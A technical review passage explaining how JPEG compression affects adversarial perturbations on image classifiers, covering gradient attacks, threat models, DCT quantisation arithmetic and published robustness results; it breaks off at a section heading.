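# JPEG compression and principal-component projection as defences against adversarial images

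## Adversarial images and the idea of filtering them before classification

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier assign it the wrong label. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, and some of the oldest and least computationally demanding are filters that process every image before it reaches the classifier. One such filter compresses the image as a JPEG and decompresses it again. Another uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which a collection of images varies most, then keeps only the part of each image that lies along those directions. Both filters discard some of the information in each image, in the hope of removing the attacker's alteration.

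### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image 221 pixels high and 221 wide therefore has 221 × 221 × 3 = 146,523 numbers. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1, and since most files store each value in 8 bits, neighbouring values are 1/255 apart. The classifier, f, is a neural network in most of this work. It turns x into one score per class, called a logit, and finally applies the softmax function, which converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Users read these as probabilities, and the class with the highest one is the label.

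Training requires a measure of error, the loss L(x, y), where y is the correct class. A common choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to y. This is close to zero when the probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The backpropagation algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight of the network, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

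An attacker runs the same algorithm but holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each of the 146,523 pixel values. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that changes of a step or two per pixel matter because their effects add up across the image. A simple example is a score that is a weighted total of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Raising each value by a small amount ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the score by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no single value moves by more than ε. For the picture above and ε = 1/255, it is about 575 times the average weight magnitude.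 Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all weights have magnitude m, random changes typically shift the score by εm√n, which is only 1.5 times m here. Real networks are not weighted totals, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

### Perturbations and their size

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the concept of adversarial examples. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gives a typical case. A network called OverFeat correctly labelled a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with probability 0.99. After a perturbation of magnitude 1/255, the network gave "rock crab" a probability of 0.93 and "agama" 0.00006.

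Write δ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is x + δ. The image is adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and the size of δ stays within a budget, ε. Two measures of size recur in this literature:

- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length.
- L∞ (L-infinity): ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single value.

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by at most eight steps. An L2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can spread across the picture or concentrate in one corner. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same perturbation. Changing all 146,523 values by 1/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.004 and an L2 size of 1.5, slightly more than the L2 size of switching two values from black to white. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner,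 2018) normalises its L2 figures by the number of pixels, so a budget of 0.005 in its tables allows a much larger perturbation than the same figure would under the plain definition.

Neither measure captures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but used both measures because most earlier work had. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave a better reason for keeping them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that although real attackers need not respect a norm, a system that fails against small, norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

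Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the label from German shepherd to Doberman, so Athalye and colleagues ran targeted attacks with randomly chosen targets. Withstanding untargeted attacks is stronger evidence for a defence than withstanding only targeted ones, because untargeted attacks are easier to carry out.

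### How attackers find a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted version subtracts the perturbation instead, using the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants. The attack needs only one gradient computation. Dziugaite and colleagues found that FGSM cut an undefended OverFeat network's accuracy on the ImageNet validation images from 58% to 23% with ε = 1/255, to 11% with 5/255 and to 9% with 10/255.

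A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, which may be a poor guide some distance away. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection back into the permitted region. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. Implementations also keep all values between 0 and 1 so that the result remains an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. The conjecture applies to attackers who have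 usable gradients, and some filters make gradients unusable.

FGSM and PGD try to maximise the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, while other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, its perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's L2 norm, against 3.5% for FGSM. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises ‖δ‖₂² plus a constant times a penalty that shrinks as the target class's logit overtakes all the others. The attack continues past the boundary until the target leads by a margin set by the parameter κ.

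An image that has only just crossed into the wrong class can return to the correct one after almost any further change. A filter that undoes DeepFool, or the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0, has therefore passed an easier test than one that undoes PGD with a large perturbation budget.

### A filter in front of the classifier

A preprocessing filter is a function g that turns an image into a similar image, g(x) ≈ x. The defended system applies g to every input, adversarial or not, and computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x).

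The defender can put g in front of an existing classifier and change nothing else, as Dziugaite and colleagues did with OverFeat. This approach requires no retraining and works with any downloadable model, but the classifier now receives images that differ somewhat from those in its training set, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures may drop. Alternatively, the defender can pass the training images through g as well and train the classifier on the results, so that its weights adapt to the filtered images.

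Retraining the classifier can make a filter seem more effective than it is. Adversarial images often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also fools another, but not always. If a researcher computes perturbations on the original classifier and then tests them on the filter with a retrained one, some will fail only because the weights have changed. A fair comparison requires computing the perturbations again on the retrained classifier.

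Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the whole system, filter included, classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if f(g(x + δ)) is correct for every δ within the budget. Researchers cannot test every δ, so they run an attack and count the images still classified correctly. The published number is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower, and it means little unless the attack and budget are reported with it.

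Reported accuracies also differ in their denominators, because some papers count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If clean accuracy is 58% and a defence keeps 80% of those images correctly labelled under attack, its robust accuracy over the whole test set is about 46%.

### What the attacker knows

The weakest opponent is the unaware attacker, who does not know that a filter is present and computes the perturbation on the classifier f alone. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this the zero-knowledge adversary.

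A better-informed attacker knows about the filter but cannot take gradients through it. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined everywhere. Backpropagation through f(g(x)) therefore gives the attacker no useful gradient. (The 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner uses "limited-knowledge" for a different adversary, one who knows the type of defence but not its trained parameters, and who practises on a substitute.) Projection onto principal components, by contrast, is linear, so gradients pass through it.

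The white-box attacker knows the filter and the classifier, including all their parameters, and adapts the attack to the combination. If the filter blocks gradients, the attacker can compute them using a smooth approximation of the filter (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). If the filter is random, the attacker knows the distribution but not the draw, and averages gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT).

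Security researchers judge a defence against a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883 that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, but Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace it and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. JPEG is a public standard, and its main setting, the quality factor, only goes up to 100, so an attacker could prepare for every value. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness to every less informed attacker, but not the reverse.

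A defence's good results can be especially misleading if it blocks the gradients that attacks usually use to find adversarial images, because the images may all still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers claimed white-box robustness, all from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part.

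A filter must thus work against attackers who are unaware of it, but success in that setting shows little about security. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying this threat model. Their verdict is fair for security claims, but the same experiments can still show what adversarial perturbations are like and whether a given filter removes them.

### The data-subspace hypothesis

Both filters are based on the idea that natural images, such as photographs of lizards, streets and faces, take up a very small part of the space of possible images. Almost every random setting of 146,523 pixel values looks like static. Dziugaite and colleagues call the part containing natural images the data subspace. They use "subspace" loosely, because the region they have in mind is complex and need not be flat, unlike a subspace in linear algebra.

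All the training images lie in or near the data subspace. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels there, so its output elsewhere is more or less arbitrary, and often confident. The hypothesis is that adversarial images lie outside the subspace. Under this hypothesis, an attacker moves an image off the subspace to a nearby point where the classifier's output happens to be wrong. A person still sees the same lizard because human perception tolerates small corruptions.

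If that is right, it suggests moving the image back to the data subspace before classifying it. The perturbation δ is the sum of a part along the subspace, δ∥, and a part perpendicular to it, δ⊥. Projecting the image onto the subspace removes δ⊥ and leaves δ∥. This restores the correct label if δ⊥ was mostly responsible for fooling the classifier and δ∥ is too weak to fool it alone.

Nobody can project an image onto the data subspace, because nobody has a usable description of it. Dziugaite and colleagues proposed using a larger set that contains it. ImageNet and most similar collections consist of JPEG files, so their images all belong to the set of pictures that JPEG compression can produce. A small arbitrary change to the pixels will almost certainly move an image out of that set, and compressing the image again brings it back in. Dziugaite and colleagues put "project" in quotation marks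 because JPEG compression is not strictly a projection. The principal-component method does use a true projection, onto a flat subspace fitted to the training images.

If the filter uses a larger set as a stand-in for the data subspace, a perturbation that stays within that set will survive even if it has left the subspace. The larger the set, the more images it can contain that are not natural. Dziugaite and colleagues offered the idea as a hypothesis and suggested examining it by applying the discrete cosine transform, the frequency analysis inside JPEG, to adversarial images.

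## What JPEG compression does to a small perturbation

JPEG shrinks an image file partly by storing an approximation of the picture, so the decompressed image differs a little from the original. Encoders have followed essentially the same sequence of operations since 1992, when the International Telecommunication Union published the JPEG standard as Recommendation T.81. The calculations below use the 0 to 255 scale of image files, on which a budget of 1/255 is a change of one level.

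### Colour conversion and averaging

The encoder first replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a luminance value, Y, which measures brightness, and two chrominance values, Cb and Cr, which measure colour. Each new value is a weighted total of the three colours plus a constant. The specification *JPEG File Interchange Format* sets the weights, which the table rounds to three decimals:

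| | Weight of red | Weight of green | Weight of blue | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.299 | 0.587 | 0.114 | 0 |
| Cb | −0.169 | −0.331 | 0.5 | 128 |
| Cr | 0.5 | −0.419 | −0.081 | 128 |

The absolute values of the weights in each row of the RGB-to-YCbCr matrix add up to 1, so a perturbation of at most ε in red, green and blue changes Y, Cb and Cr by at most ε each. To change Y by ε, an attacker has to move all three colours by ε in the same direction. If the signs are random, the changes partly cancel, and a perturbation of one level per colour typically shifts Y by about 0.67 levels.

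People see finer detail in brightness than in colour, so the encoder usually stores only the average Cb and Cr values for each two-by-two square of pixels. The Independent JPEG Group's software library does this by default for colour images (Lane, 1998, *jcparam.c*). The averaging cuts the data from three numbers per pixel to one and a half, and it cannot be reversed. It erases a colour perturbation that cancels out within each square and halves the typical size of a random one. It does not affect changes in brightness or colour changes that are uniform across a square.

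### The discrete cosine transform

The encoder next divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, padding the edges if the image does not divide evenly, and subtracts 128 from every value. A chrominance block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original picture because of the earlier averaging.

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, then converts the 64 values of a block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient is the amount of one cosine pattern in the block. Writing s(y,x) for the value in row y and column x, both counted from 0 to 7, the formula in the standard is:

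S(v,u) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ s(y,x) · cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here C(0) = 1/√2 and C is 1 otherwise. The number u sets how fast the pattern alternates from left to right, and v does the same from top to bottom. The pattern with u = v = 0 is flat, and its coefficient is eight times the average value of the block. The patterns are the same for every image, unlike principal components, which must be fitted to a collection of images.

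The DCT loses no information, because an inverse formula recovers the block's 64 values from their coefficients, apart from small numerical errors. The transform also preserves Euclidean length, so the squares of the coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the values. Because it is linear, the coefficients of a perturbed block are those of the clean block plus those of the perturbation.

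These properties determine how much a given budget can change a coefficient. Suppose an attacker changes every value in a block by one level, up or down at random. The squares of the changes add up to 64, and the DCT spreads that total over 64 coefficients, so each coefficient typically changes by about 1. An attacker who instead matches the signs to one cosine pattern concentrates the change in that pattern's coefficient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, put the limit at 8ε for a budget of ε. A perturbation can reach that limit for four of the 64 patterns, including the flat one, and for the other 60 the maximum is between 6.6ε and 7.4ε. The factor of 8 is the square root of 64. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same gap between random and coordinated changes for linear scores.

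### Step sizes and rounding

Most of the loss occurs in the next operation, which engineers call quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient S by a step size Q and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, n. The decoder later multiplies by the same step to get an approximate coefficient, R:

n = round(S / Q), R = n · Q

Every coefficient thus moves to the nearest multiple of its step. A coefficient less than half a step from zero becomes zero.

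Each pattern has its own step. The standard prints the following example for luminance, in which u increases from left to right and v from top to bottom:

| | u=0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v=0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
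| 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The steps are smallest near the top left, where the patterns vary slowly, and largest towards the bottom right, where they alternate fastest. The ITU based them on experiments with human vision and offered them "as examples only". A separate table for chrominance is coarser, with 51 of its 64 steps set to 99.

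Encoders may use any table. The familiar quality factor, q, comes from the Independent JPEG Group's library, which multiplies the example tables by a scale s:

s = 50/q if q is below 50

s = 2 − q/50 if q is 50 or more

The library rounds the resulting steps to whole numbers and allows none below 1. Quality 50 uses the tables as printed. Quality 75, the library's default, halves them, so the luminance steps run from 5 to 61, with 8 for the flat pattern. According to the ITU, halving the tables usually gives an image nearly indistinguishable from the source. At quality 25 the luminance steps are about four times as large as at quality 75, from 20 to 242, with 32 for the flat pattern. Even at quality 100 the encoder rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole number.

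The encoder finally packs the rounded numbers into a file with a lossless code, which has no effect on the picture. The decoder multiplies by the steps, inverts the DCT, adds 128, restores the colour channels to full size and converts them back to red, green and blue. It also has to return whole numbers between 0 and 255, which introduces small errors of its own. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, accordingly treat the colour averaging and the quantisation as the only lossy steps that matter. (Their appendix has two misprints that could trip up anyone who copies it. It gives the step of 101 as 10, and it sets C(u) to 0 for every u above 0, which would erase all coefficients except the block average.)

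### A grey block worked through

If every pixel in a block of a grey image has the value 130, subtracting 128 leaves 2 everywhere. The flat pattern then has a coefficient of 16, and the other 63 coefficients are zero. At quality 75 the flat pattern's step is 8, so the encoder stores 16/8 = 2, and the decoder recovers 130 for every pixel.

If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel by one level at random, the flat pattern's coefficient might become 16.75, which rounds back to 16. The other coefficients take values such as 0.7 or −1.3. The smallest step in the table is 5, so any of these within 2.5 of zero rounds back to zero. If the changes to the coefficients follow a normal distribution, which is a good approximation here, about 98% of such blocks return to a uniform 130.

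The same budget has more effect when it is concentrated in one coefficient. The pattern with u = 4 and v = 0 is a set of vertical stripes, with signs + − − + + − − + across the eight columns. Raising the plus columns by one level and lowering the minus columns by one moves this pattern's coefficient from 0 to 8 and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. At quality 75 the quantisation step for this coefficient is 12. Since 8/12 rounds to 1, the decoder produces a coefficient of 12, and the stripes come back stronger, at 1.5 levels instead of 1 before the final rounding to whole pixel values. At quality 50 the step is 24, so 8/24 rounds to 0 and the stripes disappear.

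With a budget of 8/255, the coefficient becomes 64, and none of these quality settings removes it. After compression, the stripes have a strength of 7.5 levels at quality 75, 9 levels at quality 50 and 6 levels at quality 25.

At quality 75, the flat pattern is even more reliable for the attacker. Adding one level to every pixel of a block raises the coefficient by 8, which is exactly one step. Rounding preserves a change of exactly one step whatever the original coefficient, so JPEG at its default quality leaves this perturbation intact. This does not establish whether a pattern of slightly brighter and darker blocks can fool a classifier.

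For a coefficient that is zero in the clean image, there is a simple condition under which no perturbation within the budget can survive. The coefficient returns to zero if it moves by less than half a step, and it can move by at most 8ε, so a step larger than 16ε is sufficient. Liu and colleagues derived this condition for coefficients that start on an exact multiple of the step, of which zero is one case. Applying it to the scaled luminance tables gives the number of coefficients, out of 64, for which removal is certain:

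| Budget | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 43 | 53 | 64 |
| 2/255 | 25 | 43 | 53 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 25 | 43 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The condition is conservative, since a perturbation that moves one coefficient by 8ε cannot change the other 63. Even so, the table may help explain why compression works much better against a perturbation budget of 1/255 than against 8/255. It also shows that any protection is concentrated at high frequencies, since the 25 coefficients in the bottom right entry are those with the largest steps.

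### Coefficients near a rounding boundary

A flat grey block is the best case for the defender, because almost all its coefficients are zero, and zero lies midway between two rounding boundaries. Photographs also contain edges and textures, whose coefficients can lie anywhere. Suppose a coefficient with a step of 12 has the value 5.9, just below the boundary at 6, so it rounds to 0. A perturbation that raises it by 0.2 pushes it over the boundary, and the decoder returns 12. Liu and colleagues point out that rounding can thus introduce a larger error than the perturbation itself.

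How often this happens is derived here from the rounding formula rather than measured. The derivation assumes that the clean coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, and that the perturbation does not depend on where it lies. The second assumption fits an attacker who is unaware of the compression and so has no reason to look at the boundaries. The derivation also ignores the colour averaging and the decoder's final rounding and clipping of pixel values.

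Let the perturbation raise the coefficient by d, which is positive and smaller than the step Q. The rounded value changes only if a boundary lies between the old and new coefficients. Boundaries are Q apart, so this happens with probability d/Q, and the decoded coefficient then rises by Q. Otherwise it does not change. The average change is therefore:

(d/Q) · Q + (1 − d/Q) · 0 = d

On average, rounding preserves the attacker's change exactly. In the striped pattern above, for example, a change of 8 with a step of 12 becomes 12 in two-thirds of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 8. The same holds for negative changes by symmetry. It also holds for changes larger than a step, because rounding preserves whole steps exactly and the remainder, which is smaller than a step, is preserved on average in the same way.

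Rounding leaves the average change the same but makes individual changes much more variable. The mean squared change rises from d² to (d/Q) · Q² = dQ. With d = 1 and Q = 12, one coefficient in twelve changes by 12 and the others do not change, so the mean square rises from 1 to 12. JPEG can therefore increase the Euclidean size of a small perturbation in textured parts of an image.

If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the coefficients, rounding does not change the perturbation's average effect on the score, because each coefficient still changes by the same amount on average. The variability that rounding adds acts like random noise, which tends to cancel across thousands of coefficients, while the attacker's coordinated changes add up. Under these assumptions, coarser steps make the image noisier without giving the defender a systematic advantage. A real network is not linear,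 and noise alone may restore the label of an image that has barely crossed into the wrong class, but this is weaker protection than removing the perturbation.

Real coefficients satisfy the first assumption only where they vary over a range wider than the step. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work, treat the coefficients at each frequency as following a normal or a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, and it allows the calculation to be extended. For a very small change, the share that survives on average is Q times the total probability density at the rounding boundaries. For a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, this works out as:

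surviving share = t / sinh(t), where t = Q / (√2 · σ)

If the standard deviation of the clean coefficients equals the quantisation step, 92% of a small perturbation survives on average. The share falls to 73% when the standard deviation is half the step, 34% when it is a quarter and about 1% when it is a tenth. JPEG therefore removes small perturbations reliably only where the clean coefficients cluster close to zero relative to the step. In most photographs this happens at high frequencies, where the coefficients tend to be small and the steps large. At low frequencies the coefficients are large and the steps are small, so most of a perturbation survives.

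Rounding would be just as reliable at low frequencies if the clean image had already been through JPEG with the same table and division into blocks. Its coefficients would lie almost exactly on multiples of their steps, and rounding would then remove any change smaller than half a step. This case favours the idea of Dziugaite and colleagues that recompression returns an image to the set of pictures that JPEG can produce. ImageNet pictures are JPEG files, but researchers usually resize them to fit the network, as Shin and Song did when they scaled every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and moves them relative to the blocks, so the coefficients no longer line up with the steps.

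### High-frequency perturbations

How much of a perturbation JPEG removes depends on the perturbation's frequencies. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) argue in *SHIELD* that attacks do nothing to preserve the mix of frequencies found in natural images, and so tend to add high-frequency components, which JPEG's rounding suppresses. They apply this explanation particularly to DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, both of which seek the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

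Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that FGSM perturbations are spread almost at random over all 64 DCT frequencies. They concluded that a quantisation table designed around human vision, with small steps at low frequencies, is unlikely to remove the perturbations effectively, and they proposed a redesigned table.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different attacks. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, so the perturbation's total size is fixed and only the arrangement of signs varies. If that arrangement is close to random, each frequency gets a similar share of the perturbation, and JPEG will remove much of the high-frequency part and leave much of the rest. Das and colleagues' explanation also concerns what attacks produce when nothing discourages high frequencies. Adversarial images don't have to contain high-frequency perturbations, and JPEG would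 round a perturbation built from slowly varying patterns using the smallest steps in the table.

### The cost to ordinary images

JPEG rounds the sum of the clean coefficient and the perturbation, so it cannot separate them. At quality 25, the pattern with u = v = 4, a coarse checkerboard, has a step of 136. In a flat block, a perturbation of this shape with a budget of 8/255 reaches a coefficient of 64, which is less than half a step and rounds to zero. A real texture of the same shape and strength, such as faint scales on the lizard, is also lost. At quality 75 the step is 34, so only textures of this shape weaker than about 2/255 disappear.

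Coarse steps also add structure that was not in the picture. The encoder rounds each block independently, so a gradual change in brightness can become a visible jump at the edge of a block. At quality 25, the flat pattern's step of 32 restricts a block's average brightness to multiples of four levels, and a smoothly darkening sky becomes a set of squares, each a few levels from the next. At quality 75, the jump is one level, which is hard to see.

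A classifier trained on sharper images may depend on the missing detail or respond to the artificial edges. Shin and Song measured the effect on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using ResNet-50, a standard network that they did not retrain. Its accuracy on clean images was 70.7% without the JPEG filter, 66.3% at quality 75, 64.7% at quality 50 and 60.2% at quality 25. The difference between qualities 75 and 50 is only 16 images, so it may not be a precise guide, but the loss of more than ten percentage points at quality 25 is substantial. Liu and colleagues found a loss of about 8% at quality 50 with MobileNet, a smaller network, which they had trained on JPEG images of quality 100. They attribute the loss to compression removing high-frequency features that the network had learned from its training images.

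The default setting therefore already impairs a classifier, even though people can barely see the difference. Das and colleagues found that stronger compression generally recovered more accuracy on attacked images but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones. To address this, they retrained the network on compressed images. Retraining can reduce the accuracy lost to a large rounding step, but it does not change the rounding, so a perturbation that crosses a rounding boundary still reaches the classifier.

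## JPEG against attackers who do not know about it

The simplest way to test JPEG as a defence is to compress adversarial images made by an attacker who does not know about the compression, then measure the classifier's accuracy on them. Dziugaite and colleagues did this with OverFeat on the ImageNet validation images, using JPEG at quality 75. Accuracy on unaltered images was 58%. On FGSM images, compression raised accuracy from 23% to 48% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, from 11% to 26% at 5/255, and from 9% to 17% at 10/255. JPEG therefore recovered 71% of the lost accuracy at the smallest budget, but only 32% and 16% at the two larger ones.

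The network's probabilities showed the same pattern. With a perturbation of 1/255, the attack lowered the average probability of OverFeat's original label from 0.61 to 0.13, and compression raised it to 0.41. At 10/255, the average was 0.04 both before and after compression.

### The shuffled-noise control

Compression might help only because any small disturbance spoils a finely tuned perturbation. To test this, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG made to each adversarial image, shuffled them randomly across the image, and added them to the adversarial image. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the changes but removes their relation to the picture. Accuracy at 1/255 was 7% with the shuffled changes, compared with 48% with real JPEG and 23% with no filter.

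Noise of the same size lowered accuracy, so JPEG's benefit must come from the way its changes fit the image. The control does not identify which part of JPEG is responsible, because shuffling destroys the effects of the colour averaging, the blocks and the rounding together. Dziugaite and colleagues do not report accuracy for unaltered images with shuffled noise, so some of the fall to 7% may be damage that the noise would do to any image.

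### Other early experiments

A month earlier, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had instead fixed the budget at 16/255 and varied the JPEG quality. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and the Inception v3 network. Besides FGSM, they tried an iterated version that moves each value by one level per step and stays within the budget, much like PGD but starting from the unaltered image. A third attack took the same small steps towards the class that the network considered least likely. They took the images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and measured the share that a transformation returned to the correct label, which they called the destruction rate. They published the JPEG results as curves and summarised them together with those for blur and noise, reporting that destruction rates for the iterated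 attacks could reach 80% to 90% and that no transformation destroyed every adversarial image.

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG on smaller images, at qualities from 100 down to 20. On CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, FGSM with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) cut accuracy from 82.9% to 29.0%, and DeepFool cut it to 27.4%. On German traffic signs, scaled to 48 by 48 pixels, FGSM with a budget of 0.08 (about 20/255) cut accuracy from 97.8% to 41.0%, and DeepFool cut it to 68.2%. They plotted the effect of plain JPEG as a drop in the attacks' success rate.

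Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other filters, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They attacked the network with FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, each at several perturbation sizes. All five filters partly undid the attacks. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops worked especially well, classifying 40% to 60% of attacked images correctly, compared with a clean accuracy of 76%. The JPEG results again appear only as curves.

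Most of the numbers in this section come from three 2018 studies. In the *SHIELD* paper, Das and colleagues tested plain JPEG on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet-v2 50 network they had not retrained. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, used Inception v3 and 1,000 ImageNet images. They set the compression level by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead of quality factor. PSNR measures in decibels how closely the compressed image matches its input, and lower values mean stronger compression. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, compared JPEG at quality 23 with several other filters on Inception v3, using 1,000 images from a 2017 competition.

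The table gives accuracies in per cent. A dash means that the study gives no number.

| Experiment and JPEG settings | Attack and budget | No filter | Milder JPEG | Stronger JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and colleagues, OverFeat; quality 75 | none | 58 | – | – |
| | FGSM, 1/255 | 23 | 48 | – |
| | FGSM, 5/255 | 11 | 26 | – |
| | FGSM, 10/255 | 9 | 17 | – |
| Das and colleagues (2018), ResNet-v2 50; quality 100 and 20 | none | 75.6 | 75.0 | 67.7 |
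| | DeepFool | 9.8 | 74.4 | 67.3 |
| | Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 10.3 | 74.4 | 67.3 |
| | iterated FGSM, 4/255 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 62.4 |
| | FGSM, 4/255 | 18.4 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Aydemir and colleagues, Inception v3; 31 dB and 25 dB | FGSM, 5/255 | 22.1 | 36.9 | 49.9 |
| | FGSM, 10/255 | 24.4 | 26.0 | 45.7 |
| | FGSM, 20/255 | 26.6 | 28.3 | 31.7 |
| | iterated FGSM, 15/255 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 45.2 |
| Shaham and colleagues, Inception v3; quality 23 | none | 95.6 | – | 88.3 |

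### Minimal perturbations and larger ones

JPEG removes almost all the effect of the two minimal-perturbation attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Das and colleagues (2018) reported that accuracy on these images stayed within 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images at every quality from 100 to 20. For FGSM images with a budget of 4/255, the gap was 31 points at quality 100 and still 12 points at quality 20. Results from Dziugaite and colleagues show that JPEG also works better against smaller perturbations within a single attack.

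DeepFool's minimal perturbations were extremely small in this test. Das and colleagues report that their L2 size relative to the image was 0.0020, compared with 0.0597 for FGSM. Since FGSM changed every value by four levels, this ratio implies that DeepFool typically changed values by about 0.13 of a level. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole levels, so saving the picture without compression would round most of these changes away. The comparison includes no test of rounding alone, so it is unclear how much of the recovery needed JPEG.

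In their 2017 experiments, Das and colleagues noticed that DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10 fell most steeply at quality 100, where JPEG's rounding is finest. Because the encoder averages the colour channels at every quality setting, they suggested that DeepFool mainly alters colour. DeepFool's perturbations are so small that rounding to whole levels is a simpler explanation. The later FGSM result is better evidence for the colour hypothesis. At quality 100 every rounding step is 1, while FGSM with a budget of 4/255 and nearly random signs moves a typical luminance coefficient by two or three. Rounding can remove little of that, yet accuracy rose from 18.4% to 44.0%. Colour averaging is the most likely cause, if the encoder used it by default.

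Minimal attacks are also easier for JPEG to undo because they stop just past the class boundary. Guo and colleagues reduced this advantage by enlarging the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations beyond the size needed to change the label. Das and colleagues declined to do so in 2018, arguing that it violates the attacks' optimisation criteria. It does, but an attacker need not stop at the smallest perturbation that works. The near-perfect recovery from minimal attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well JPEG works against an attacker willing to make slightly more visible changes.

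### Lower quality and its cost

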